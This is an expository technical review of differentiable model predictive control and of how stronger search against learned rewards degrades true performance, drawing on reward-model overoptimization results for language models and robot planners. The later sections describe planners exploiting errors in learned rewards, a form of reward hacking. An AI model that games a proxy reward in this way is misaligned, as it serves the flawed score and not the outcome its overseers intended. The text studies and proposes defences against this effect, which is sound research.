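Suppose the single move can't exceed 0.6. As $q$ rises, the action grows until $q=1.5$ and then stays at 0.6. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is 0.16 just below $q=1.5$ and zero just above it. The derivative doesn't exist at $q=1.5$, where a solver returns either 0.16 or zero depending on whether it counts the limit as active.

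The zero gradient causes more trouble than the kink. If training starts at $q=3$ and the expert moves by 0.3, the planner moves by 0.6. The gradient there is zero, so training never changes $q$, even though a weight of 0.43 would match the expert.

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *DiffTune-MPC*, using a simulated mass moving along a line. They tuned its controller under three limits on the force, and training reduced the tracking error least under the tightest limit. Tight limits also restrict what the best possible controller can do, so the test doesn't show how much of the smaller improvement was due to missing gradients.

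### One more LQR solve

A planner that looks 20 steps ahead for a seven-joint arm has a Hessian with 19,600 entries, and inverting it directly ignores the step-by-step structure of the problem. Amos, Jimenez and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, found a cheaper way. Training needs only the gradient of the loss $L$, not the full derivative of the plan. Without active limits, that gradient comes from one small problem:

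$$d = \arg\min_{d}\; \tfrac12 d^\top\nabla^2_{aa}\hat{C}\,d + (\nabla_a L)^\top d, \qquad \nabla_\theta L = (\nabla^2_{a\theta}\hat{C})^\top d.$$

For linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the small problem is an LQR problem. It has the same matrices as the planner's problem, but it starts from a zero state, and the slope of the loss replaces the linear part of the cost. The usual backward pass solves it and can reuse matrices the planner has already factorised. If an action is at a limit, the solver sets the corresponding entry of $d$ to zero.

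In the example, the slope of the loss is $-0.3$ and the curvature is 2, so $d=0.15$. Multiplying $d$ by the mixed derivative, $-0.5$, gives the gradient found earlier, $-0.075$.

When the dynamics are nonlinear, the planner repeats its LQR approximation until the plan stops changing, and the gradient is computed from the last approximation. This gradient is exact for linear dynamics but generally not for nonlinear ones, although Amos and colleagues call it exact. Like iLQR, the last approximation leaves out the second derivatives of the dynamics, which affect how far the converged plan moves when the cost changes. If a move of $u$ took the point to $u^2$ instead of $u$, the best action would be 0.71 and its true derivative with respect to $q$ would be 0.35, but the formula without second derivatives would give 0.24. Training would still move $q$ in the right direction, but more slowly.

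### Solvers that stop early

Earlier work mostly unrolled the solver, which means recording every operation of every iteration and differentiating through the whole record, as if the iterations were layers of a neural network. Time and memory use grow with the number of iterations. In the timing tests of Amos and colleagues, the implicit backward pass took almost no time by comparison.

The implicit formula assumes that the solver has reached an optimum. Real planners often run out of time first, and with neural-network dynamics the iterations may never converge. Suppose the one-move planner takes only a single gradient step of size 0.1 from $u=0$. It outputs $0.1q$, which is 0.1 at $q=1$, and the derivative with respect to $q$ is also 0.1. The implicit formula, applied at the same point, gives a derivative of 0.45.

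Unrolling gives the correct 0.1, but it trains the cost for a solver that stops after one step. To make that solver move by 0.8, training raises $q$ to 8. A solver that ran to convergence with the same cost would move by 0.89.

As a compromise, *Imperative MPC* (He, Qiu and Geng, 2025) runs the planner to convergence without recording its steps, then runs one more iteration and differentiates through only that one. Because the slope is zero at an optimum, the derivative of a single Newton-like step nearly matches the one from the implicit formula. Standard software can compute it without a new derivation for each problem.

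One method trains a drone's sensor model and the planner's dynamics model rather than a cost. The loss is the gap between the state the model predicts and the state estimated from the motion sensor, so training needs no expert. Starting from guesses that were off by 50%, training recovered the drone's mass to within 1.7% and its moment of inertia to within 3.5%. The effect on control was small. In simulated recoveries from a 20-degree tilt, the average attitude error fell from 0.728 to 0.684 degrees, but a separately trained sensor network with an ordinary planner reached 0.685.

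### Copying an expert

Amos and colleagues trained planners to reproduce an expert planner's actions on two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The learned cost was a weighted distance to a goal state, and training had to find both the weights and the goal. Learning both at once was unstable, so they alternated between the two every 10 passes through the data. In nearly every case, the trained planners outperformed a neural network that learned from the same actions, and they often recovered the expert's true cost. They had a large advantage because the expert's cost had exactly the form they were fitting.

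The training problem can be non-convex even when the planning problem is convex. In another test, the planner was given the expert's quadratic cost, and its linear dynamics were learned from the expert's behaviour. Four of eight runs found the true dynamics. The others settled in local minima of the imitation loss, far from the true dynamics.

The team also gave the expert a pendulum with friction and wind, neither of which the learner's model could represent. A model trained through the planner imitated the expert better than one fitted to predict the next state, though its predictions were slightly worse. Its parameters had moved away from the best physical description to compensate for the missing forces.

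Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Model Predictive Controllers with Real-Time Attention for Real-World Navigation*, applied imitation to a wheeled robot in offices. They kept an engineer's cost $\bar{c}$ and added a learned residual:

$$c(x,u) = \bar{c}(x,u) + \begin{bmatrix}x\\u\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}\! P^\top P\begin{bmatrix}x\\u\end{bmatrix} + p^\top\begin{bmatrix}x\\u\end{bmatrix}.$$

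A neural network computes $P$ and $p$ from a map of the robot's surroundings. The residual is always bowl-shaped because of the form $P^\top P$. The planner needs to run the network only once per map, since the resulting quadratic applies to every candidate plan.

One test resembled the TwoRoom task, with the goal on the far side of a wall. The engineer's cost drew the robot to the point on the wall nearest the goal, and it got through the doorway in only 24 of 100 simulated trials. After training on 2,000 demonstrations from a planner that knew the route, it got through in 86. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary route planner would also solve this problem. On a real, cluttered course, where a route planner supplied rough waypoints, the trained robot did better than both the engineer's cost alone and a network of the same design that predicted a target state without being trained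 through the planner. Each controller had only ten runs on this course. The team collected separate demonstrations for each scenario, including some that started close to a collision so that the robot would learn to recover.

### Measuring what the controller achieves

In these imitation experiments, the loss compares a single plan with an expert's, so it covers only the time span of that plan. Tao and colleagues instead run the controller for a whole task, replanning at every step, and compute the loss on the result. Their drone planner planned half a second ahead, while the loss covered about ten seconds of flight.

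The gradient has to include the fact that a change in the cost alters each action, which alters the next state, which alters the next plan. Let $\pi(x,\theta)$ be the first action of the plan made from state $x$, and let $S_k$ be the derivative of the state at step $k$ with respect to the parameters. Then $S_0=0$ and

$$S_{k+1} = (f_x + f_u\,\pi_x)\,S_k + f_u\,\pi_\theta,$$

where subscripts denote derivatives of the dynamics $f$ and the controller $\pi$. Implicit differentiation supplies $\pi_x$ and $\pi_\theta$.

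If the one-move planner acts twice, it goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. After the first move, $S_1=0.25$. For the second move, $\pi_x=-0.5$ and $\pi_q=0.125$, so $S_2=0.5\times0.25+0.125=0.25$. If the loss is the squared distance from the goal after two moves, its gradient in $q$ is $2\times(-0.25)\times0.25=-0.125$.

That loss ignores effort, so training would raise $q$ forever. Similarly, Tao and colleagues scored their drone only on how closely it followed its path, and training pushed the weights on control effort down to 0.01, the lowest value allowed.

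Training used 11 paths of the same shape, flown at different speeds in a simulator with realistic aerodynamics and sensor noise. The average position error fell from 11.3 to 8.2 cm. On nine evaluation paths, most of them new, the learned weights beat hand-tuned ones by 2% to 34%.

The result depended on where training started. Training from the hand-tuned weights hardly improved them, which suggests that they were near a local minimum. Restarting with the position weights halved led to the better solution.

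### Learning from rewards

Computing a gradient through the closed loop requires a loss without jumps, but a crash makes the loss jump. In *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023) train racing drones by reinforcement learning, which needs no derivative of the reward. The drone receives a reward for progress towards the next gate, plus 10 points for passing it, and loses 10 points for a collision.

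A neural network receives the drone's velocity, its orientation and the positions of the next two gates. It outputs a quadratic cost for each step of the plan, and a planner minimises that cost using a known model of the drone. During training, the system adds random noise to the planner's action. A second network, the critic, learns a value function. When a noisy action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely. If noise changed the one-move planner's action from 0.5 to 0.6 and the result was better than predicted, training would push the action upwards by raising $q$, since $du^\ast/dq$ is positive.

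The extended version of the paper compares this system with a plain network trained on the same rewards and with a conventional controller that tracks a precomputed fast trajectory. The team simulated flights from a wider range of starting positions than in training, and flights through an unfamiliar gust with a force 1.5 times the drone's weight. The table gives the share of successful flights.

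| Test | Planner with learned cost | Plain network | Tracking controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal track, wider starts | 90.4% | 74.8% | 64.9% |
| Vertical track, wider starts | 64.5% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| Vertical track, gust | 83.3% | 6.5% | 0% |

The tracking controller won on the vertical track by flying slowly. It averaged 4 metres per second, compared with 10 for the other two.

In familiar conditions, the planner had no such advantage. On a real racetrack, both learned systems took about 5.4 seconds per lap, and the planner reached 21 metres per second. The planner finished 87.5% of its runs and the network 85.7%, but these percentages could come from as few as eight runs for the planner and seven for the network. Training the planner took 11.5 hours, compared with 21 minutes for the network, because every training step has to solve planning problems. The planner also needs an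 accurate model of the drone beforehand, and the team retrained it from scratch for each track.

The planner used on the real track looked only two steps ahead, so the learned cost had to represent nearly everything that mattered later in the race. Romero and colleagues trained a two-step planner to hover and compared its learned cost with the critic's value function. A linear formula could predict the cost at the last planned step from the slope and curvature of that function. The same procedure failed on random data. The learned cost therefore acted as a terminal cost, at least in this simple task, although nobody had trained it to match one.

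### When the true cost is the wrong one to use

A designer who knows the true cost may still get better behaviour by giving the planner a different one. *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) searches for such a surrogate cost without needing a gradient through the planner. The method works much like CEM, but samples cost weights instead of plans. It scores each sample by running the planner with those weights for the whole task and adding up the true cost.

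This search evaluates the complete behaviour from each run, so it can detect improvements that a derivative of the plan misses when the plan jumps from one minimum to another. But it needs many runs, and more as the number of weights grows. Jain and colleagues adjusted only a handful of weights and tested 85 candidates.

A simulated car planned 5 steps ahead in tasks lasting 15 or 20 steps. In one scenario, a slow car blocked the lane. Changing lanes incurred a cost immediately, while the benefit of driving faster came mostly after the fifth step, so a planner using the true cost stayed behind the slow car. The surrogate cost penalised staying in the centre of the lane, so the car changed lanes, and the true cost of the drive fell by 86%.

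A learned terminal cost, the usual remedy for a short horizon, reduced the true cost by 60%, and adding the surrogate raised the reduction to 80%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other, but if all three percentages use the same baseline, the surrogate alone did slightly better than the combination.

In one of the other two scenarios, the planner's local search failed to find the option of slowing down, letting another car pass and then merging. A surrogate reduced the true cost by 24%. In the other, a slow driver ahead was about to choose between two lanes. The planner braked and picked a lane early because it didn't account for the fact that it would replan after the driver chose. With the surrogate, it kept its speed, waited for the driver to choose and took the free lane, which cut the true cost by 49%.

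The team also tested the surrogates from 24 new starting states. In the first two scenarios, a surrogate fitted to a single start still helped. In the lane-choice scenario, surrogates fitted to fewer than five starts were often worse than the true cost.

### A cost for one planner only

Extending the one-move example to two moves shows why a surrogate may not suit another planner. The true cost is half the squared final distance from the goal plus half the square of each move. A planner that looks one step ahead treats each move as its last, so it makes the first move too large. Lowering $q$ to 0.65 shortens its moves and gives the best result it can achieve. A planner that looks two steps ahead already divides the effort correctly, so the same change makes its moves too small. The table gives the true cost of each planner's behaviour.

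| Planner | True weights, $q=1$ | Surrogate, $q=0.65$ |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 0.188 | 0.174 |
| Looks two steps ahead | 0.167 | 0.174 |

A cost can also compensate for errors in the dynamics model. Jain and colleagues added a crosswind that the planner's model left out, and their search found surrogates that performed about as well as those for still air. If the wind dropped, or an engineer corrected the model, the cost would still compensate for the crosswind and steer the car the wrong way.

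It is unclear how far these results extend to neural-network costs with many minima. The learned costs in the gradient-based experiments were quadratic over any one plan, so they could not have a false minimum like the one at $x=3$. The navigation and racing networks could still output the wrong quadratic in an unfamiliar state.

A surrogate may also be less safe than the true cost when a better planner uses it. In the merging scenario, the surrogate helped the local search partly by lowering the penalty for collisions. That was harmless for a planner with a five-step horizon and a single starting guess, because the resulting drive still had a low true cost. A planner that searched more widely might find a faster merge that the lower penalty no longer rules out. Jain and colleagues did not test their surrogates with a different planner, so an engineer who lengthens the horizon or improves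 the search should refit the surrogate before relying on it.

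## What happens to true performance when the search gets stronger?

A planner that keeps the best-scored of many plans tends to keep one whose score is too high, even if the scores are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, the practice of ranking options by their estimated value. Suppose three options are each worth exactly 0, and an analyst estimates each one with an unbiased random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the option that looks best is worth, on average, 0.85 less than its estimate. With ten such options, the average gap is 1.54.

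Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $J(a)$ be the true return of plan $a$, which is its true cost with the sign reversed, and let $\hat{J}(a)$ be the return that a learned reward predicts. Higher is now better, so the dangerous errors are positive. If $\hat{a}$ is the best-scored plan and $a^\ast$ the truly best one, then

$$\hat{J}(\hat{a}) - J(\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat{J}(\hat{a}) - J(a^\ast) \;\ge\; \hat{J}(a^\ast) - J(a^\ast).$$

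The first step holds because no plan has a higher true return than $a^\ast$, and the second holds because no plan has a higher score than $\hat{a}$. If the scores are unbiased, the right side is zero on average, so the left side, which is the optimism of the chosen plan, is at least zero on average.

The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then chosen more often. For true values of $-1$, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), which replaced a figure of 0.22 caused by a simulation error. A planner that tries small variations of one plan often compares plans of nearly equal true value, where the effect is largest.

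Keeping the current plan unless a new one scores higher doesn't avoid the problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a case with a single candidate that is truly 1 unit worse than the current choice, measured with an error of standard deviation 1. The candidate looks better only 16% of the time, but when it does, its measured gain is too high by 1.53 units on average.

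### Overrated plans and worse plans

An overrated plan can still be a good plan. Suppose the true returns and the errors both follow normal distributions around zero and are independent of each other. Then, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show, the average true return of a plan with score $\hat{J}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[J \mid \hat{J}] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(J)}{\mathrm{Var}(J)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\,\hat{J}, \qquad e=\hat{J}-J.$$

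If true performance and scoring error both have variance 1, a plan's true performance is on average half its score. The highest-scoring of 10 plans has an average score of 2.2 and an average true performance of 1.1. With 256 plans, these rise to 4.0 and 2.0. A stronger search therefore finds a better plan, but it also widens the gap between score and true performance.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior guess, and to shrink noisier estimates more. This makes the prediction accurate, but if all the plans are equally uncertain, it shrinks every score by the same factor and the planner picks the same plan as it would without shrinkage.

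True performance falls only if the errors behave differently. Suppose the learned reward overrates one plan in 100 by 10 units and scores all the others correctly. The plan with the highest score then has an average true reward of 1.4 with 10 samples, 1.1 with 100 and 0.8 with 256, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an overrated plan. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes a similar distinction for language models. A penalty on KL divergence protects against errors whose large values are extremely rare, but not against errors with heavy tails.

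### The precedent in language models

Gao and colleagues measured such a decline in language models before anyone had measured it in robot planners. Developers often train language models to produce answers that a learned reward model scores highly, but having people check the results at every stage is expensive. The team therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers that it had ranked. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

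With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-$n$, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the curve, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

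Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. MPPI also has a KL penalty, weighted by its temperature.

### Searching around a cloned policy

Bakshi and Bose tested whether robot planners show the same pattern. Their MPPI planner uses the exact simulator and searches around the plan of a cloned policy, which copies the data. The learned reward is a small neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. They use planning with the true reward as the control.

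Two of the tasks are HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, the one-legged robot. Their labels come from a public set of 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons per task, which match the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. In the other tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. A program designed to make random mistakes labelled up to 2,000 pairs per task, and its labels match the true ranking on 86–88% of them. Bakshi and Bose also labelled drawer and plate clips themselves, without knowing which clip had the higher return. Their labels match the true ranking on over 97% of the pairs they could decide.

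The table shows the average true return for gentle search (temperature 3) and hard search (0.01).

| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Learned reward, gentle | Learned reward, hard | True reward, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 2,000 synthetic | 898 | 899 | 948 | 1,090 |
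| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Plate, 2,000 synthetic | 1,111 | 977 | 319 | 1,139 |

In the drawer task with human labels, the learned reward had a held-out accuracy of 0.97, the highest in the study, yet hard search opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs. The cloned policy opened it in 10 of 10. Gentle search with the same learned reward opened it in all 20, so whether the search succeeded depended on the temperature.

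The contrast with the control is clearest on HalfCheetah. As the search got stronger, the return fell from 480 to 262 with the learned reward but rose from 884 to 980 with the true reward. The stronger search with the learned reward may also have done worse than the cloned policy, but this is less certain because the policy's average return of 412 has a standard error of 114.

The Hopper results are weak evidence that stronger search exploits the learned reward. Hard search lowered the return from 575 to 396 even with the true reward, because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead and doesn't account for falls after that. Under hard search, the returns with the true and learned rewards differ by only 40 points, which is within the noise.

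On the window task, search raised the return from 295 for a plain average of the proposals to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels. Adding noise to the cloned policy's plan lowered the return only slightly there, and selecting among the noisy plans more than made up for it. On the other tasks, noise lowered the return two to seven times as much, and selection with a learned reward recovered only part of the loss. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for planners that work from images. If errors in the predicted cost are small compared with the gap between good and bad plans, a failure means that the search never tried a good plan, so more samples help. If the errors are large, the plan with the lowest predicted cost is mostly the one whose cost is most underestimated, and a larger search mostly lowers the predicted cost rather than the true cost.

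Bakshi and Bose repeated parts of the test under less artificial conditions. With a learned dynamics model, hard search still lowered the return on HalfCheetah and the drawer task when it optimised a learned reward, but not when it optimised the true reward. A reward learned from camera images ranked held-out pairs almost as well as the original (0.87 against 0.88), but hard search using it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

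The study is a preprint that uses only simulated tasks and small networks, and Bakshi and Bose provided all the human labels themselves. Most averages cover 10 runs (five trained rewards, each with two starting states), and the main comparisons cover 20. The researchers used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, for the experiment code, derivations and writing, and they state that they reviewed all of it. The central bound is short enough to check by hand, but the experiments need independent replication.

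### Why accurate labels were not enough

The problem with the human drawer labels was the 55 of 300 pairs that the person couldn't decide, which training treated as ties. When Bakshi and Bose instead ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 random pairs from this set didn't change the success rate, but dropping the 55 undecided pairs reduced it to zero. The planner compares many slightly different plans, so it needs the order of close pairs, which people skip and accuracy figures leave out.

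The correlation $\rho$ between learned and true return across the planner's own proposals is a better predictor of success. The drawer reward trained on 500 synthetic labels ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its $\rho$ was only 0.07. The learned Hopper reward barely correlated with the true reward step by step on the labelled data (0.08), but its $\rho$ was 0.66. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of learned judges for robot policies, raises the same objection to published agreement rates, which researchers measure before anyone has searched against the judges.

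Hard search failed in two ways. With synthetic drawer labels, it raised the learned reward's total for the episode while the true return fell. The arm parked in a corner of the workspace that the data never covered, much as the point on the line goes to $x=3$. With human labels, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle, and the learned total for the episode fell along with the true one. Bakshi and Bose interpret this second pattern, without claiming to have proven it, as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step. The planner keeps choosing plans that look good, then replans before the predicted reward arrives.

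Value functions learned from experience have a related problem. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding a planner to MR.Q, which normally acts through a learned policy, made the value function's predictions too high in nearly every environment tested.

### True return and distance from the proposals

For MPPI, a simple condition fixes the point at which harder search starts to hurt. Let $p_i$ be the weight on plan $i$, proportional to $\exp(\eta\hat{J}_i)$, where $\eta=1/\lambda$ grows as the temperature $\lambda$ falls. Differentiating the weights gives $dp_i/d\eta = p_i(\hat{J}_i - \mathbb{E}_p[\hat{J}])$, and therefore

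$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_p[J] = \mathrm{Cov}_p(J,\hat{J}).$$

Lowering the temperature raises the average true return as long as the learned and true returns correlate positively under the current weights on the plans. Take three plans with learned returns of 0, 1 and 2 and true returns of 0, 2 and 1. The learned returns correctly rank the bad plan last but reverse the order of the two good ones. Equal weights give an average true return of 1. Lowering the temperature to about 1 takes most of the weight off the bad plan and raises the average to 1.15. Lowering it further shifts weight from the better of the two good plans to the worse one, and the average falls back towards 1.

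Near the start of the search, the true gain is approximately $\sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma(J)\,d$, where $\sigma(J)$ is the standard deviation of the true returns across the proposals and $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence. This formula predicted the measured slope to within 6% in 11 of 13 settings. Over the full range of temperatures, the true return on each task followed a curve of the form $ad-bd^2$, the same shape as in language models. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the true return rose at first and then fell, peaking near $d=1.2$ and $d=1.0$ respectively. With 500 labels, it fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks and rose throughout on the window task.

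The slope improved slowly with more labels. On the drawer, the slope grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels and turned positive at about 1,200 labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) report similarly slow growth for language models. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found the best $n$ for each. The largest achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

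Their theory implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should also grow with that logarithm, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of KL, or roughly ten times as many samples in best-of-$n$. The theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are unrelated, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A neural network, however, generalises from its comparisons, sometimes wrongly. On the plate task, quadrupling the labels to 2,000 didn't make hard search any safer.

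### How much gain can a planner guarantee?

Suppose the planner knows nothing about its errors except their standard deviation across the proposals, $\sigma_e$. Let $w_i=Np_i$ be the factor by which it increases the weight of plan $i$ over an equal share. The predicted gain over equal weights is

$$\hat\Delta = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)\,\hat{J}_i,$$

and the true gain $\Delta$ is the same expression with $J_i$. The difference between them depends only on the errors. Because the values of $w_i-1$ add up to zero, subtracting the average error $\bar{e}$ changes nothing:

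$$\hat\Delta-\Delta = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)(e_i-\bar{e}).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average of products is never larger than the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

$$|\hat\Delta-\Delta| \le \sigma_e\,s, \qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}.$$

The quantity $s^2$ is the chi-squared ($\chi^2$) divergence, another measure of how far the weights have moved from the proposals. The true gain is at least $\hat\Delta-\sigma_e s$. This bound is tight, because an error proportional to $w_i-1$ reaches it exactly.

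Picking the single best of 256 plans gives $s=\sqrt{255}$, or about 16. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. The next table gives the guarantee for that choice and for averaging over several of the best plans. All values are in standard deviations of the score.

| Plans kept | Distance $s$ | Predicted gain | Guarantee, $\sigma_e=0.1$ | Guarantee, $\sigma_e=0.3$ |
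|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | +1.2 | −2.0 |
| Best 4 | 7.9 | 2.5 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| Best 16 | 3.9 | 2.0 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| Best 128 | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Picking the single best-scoring plan could lose 2 standard deviations even when the error spread is only 0.3. If the error is unrelated to the true return, that spread corresponds to a correlation of 0.95 between learned and true returns, far higher than any in the drawer experiment.

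The guarantee for the single best plan weakens as the number of samples grows. With an error spread of 0.1, it falls from $+1.2$ at 256 samples to about 0.1 at 1,000 and $-6.1$ at 10,000, because $s$ grows with $\sqrt{N}$ while the top score hardly rises. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a matching result for language models by constructing a case in which the loss grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$ times the reward model's error, up to a ceiling.

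The guarantee assumes the worst case, where the largest error falls on the plan the planner picks. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, as in the basic optimizer's curse, the best of 256 plans with an error spread of 0.3 would gain about 2.5 instead of losing 2. The worst case still matters, because Bakshi and Bose found that hard search gained more on average than a cautious rule in 10 of 13 settings but lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst state. An arm that replans 150 times in an episode has many chances to reach such a state.

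#### The best temperature for the worst case

The cautious rule chooses the weights with the highest guarantee. These have the form

$$w_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat{J}_i-c}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $c$ makes the weights average 1. A plan's weight grows in proportion to its score above $c$, instead of exponentially. For a given temperature $\lambda$, these weights maximise $\hat\Delta-\frac{\lambda}{2}s^2$, so a small increase in $s$ adds $\lambda s$ to the predicted gain for each unit of distance. The same unit of distance costs $\sigma_e$ in the guarantee. The best place to stop is where the two are equal:

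$$\lambda s = \sigma_e.$$

The planner can compute the left side from its own weights. As long as every plan has some weight, $\lambda s$ equals the standard deviation of the learned returns, $\sigma(\hat{J})$. If the error spread is at least that large, the error can cancel the gain in learned return from even a small move away from equal weights, so no amount of search can guarantee an improvement. The planner should then give every plan the same weight.

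If the errors are unrelated to the true return, $\sigma_e=\sigma(\hat{J})\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is less than $\sigma(\hat{J})$ whenever the correlation $\rho$ isn't zero. Any positive correlation therefore allows some guaranteed gain, though the gain would be tiny at the drawer's correlation of 0.07.

When given the true error spread, the rule didn't lose at any of the 2,042 states where Bakshi and Bose checked it. This result covers only the choice among proposals at one state. A robot can still lose return because the proposals are noisy, because MPPI executes an average, or because of something that happens after the plan ends. On the plate task, selection gained true return over the whole episode, and the loss came from beyond the horizon. The bound also applies only to planners that reweight samples. *CriticJEPA* (2026) points out that part of each step in a gradient planner increases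 optimism.

### Measuring the error from 100 pairs

The rule needs the error spread, which a robot doesn't know. Disagreement between several learned rewards is one estimate, but it came out up to 2.8 times too low, because rewards trained on the same labels share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead calibrate the rule with comparisons of the planner's own proposals:

1. Before the robot starts work, rank 100 pairs of proposals and let $c$ be the share that the learned reward orders the same way.
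2. Estimate the correlation as $\hat\rho=\sin(\pi(c-\tfrac12))$, which is exact for normally distributed returns.
3. At each step, set $\sigma_e=\sigma(\hat{J})\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ and find the temperature at which $\lambda s=\sigma_e$. If $\hat\rho$ is zero or negative, weight all plans equally.

If the learned reward orders 70 of the 100 pairs correctly, the estimated correlation is 0.59. If it orders 50 correctly, the estimate is zero and the planner doesn't search.

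In the main test, an oracle that knew the true returns ranked the pairs. When Bakshi and Bose ranked them, they called about 70% of the pairs ties. They decided only the easy pairs, which made the learned reward look better than it was. The planner opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs when calibrated by the person whose labels had trained the reward, and in 10 of 10 when calibrated by the other person. Correcting for the ties raised the first result to 10 of 10. But this kind of correction cannot detect a bias that the person calibrating the planner shares with the learned reward.

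### Which fixes helped

The table compares true returns under hard search with those of three fixes. The first is a cautious ensemble, which trains five rewards and subtracts their disagreement from their average. The second is an adaptive rule, which adjusts its temperature automatically and uses $\chi^2$ weights. The third is a calibrated rule, which uses the oracle's rankings.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic | Drawer, 300 human | Plate, 500 synthetic |
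|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, no fix | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Adaptive temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The ensemble helped where the arm had moved into unfamiliar states, because the five rewards gave different values there. It did not help on the plate task and barely helped with the human drawer labels, where the five rewards had the same errors. The adaptive temperature did best on the two walking robots but failed with human labels.

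The calibrated rule was the safest. It succeeded in all 150 runs on the arm and kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks with synthetic labels. Much of that safety came from searching very little. With human labels it did not search at all, and its return of 852 is the return from averaging the proposals. In four of the five settings, the cloned policy scored higher without a planner. The rule also missed some of the available gain on the window task, where hard search was the right choice.

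Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped more. Bakshi and Bose used 250 of the 500 synthetic drawer labels on ordinary data, ran the planner with the resulting reward, and used the other 250 on the trajectories it produced. Hard search then scored 834 instead of 504. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, with the drawer open in 10 of 10 runs. This combination was the only fix with 500 labels that beat the cloned policy on this task, and it matched the result with 2,000 ordinary labels.

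Changing the search algorithm can also make true performance much worse. A CEM planner that added the ensemble's disagreement to the reward instead of subtracting it was the strongest optimiser when it had the true reward. With learned rewards, it scored 68 on the plate task and never succeeded, and removing the disagreement term didn't fix this.

### Choosing the best of several actions

Some robots search without a dynamics model. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. *RoboMonkey* (2025) samples several actions from such a model, fits a distribution to them, draws new candidates from that distribution, scores them with a learned reward and executes the highest-scoring one. Selecting the best of $N$ candidates is the zero-temperature limit of MPPI.

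Bakshi and Bose tried the method with noisy copies of the cloned policy's action. A single noisy action scored 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. Using a reward trained on 500 pairs to pick the best of 16 noisy actions lowered the scores to 530 and 375. With 2,000 pairs, picking the best of $N$ noisy actions beat using a single one for every $N$.

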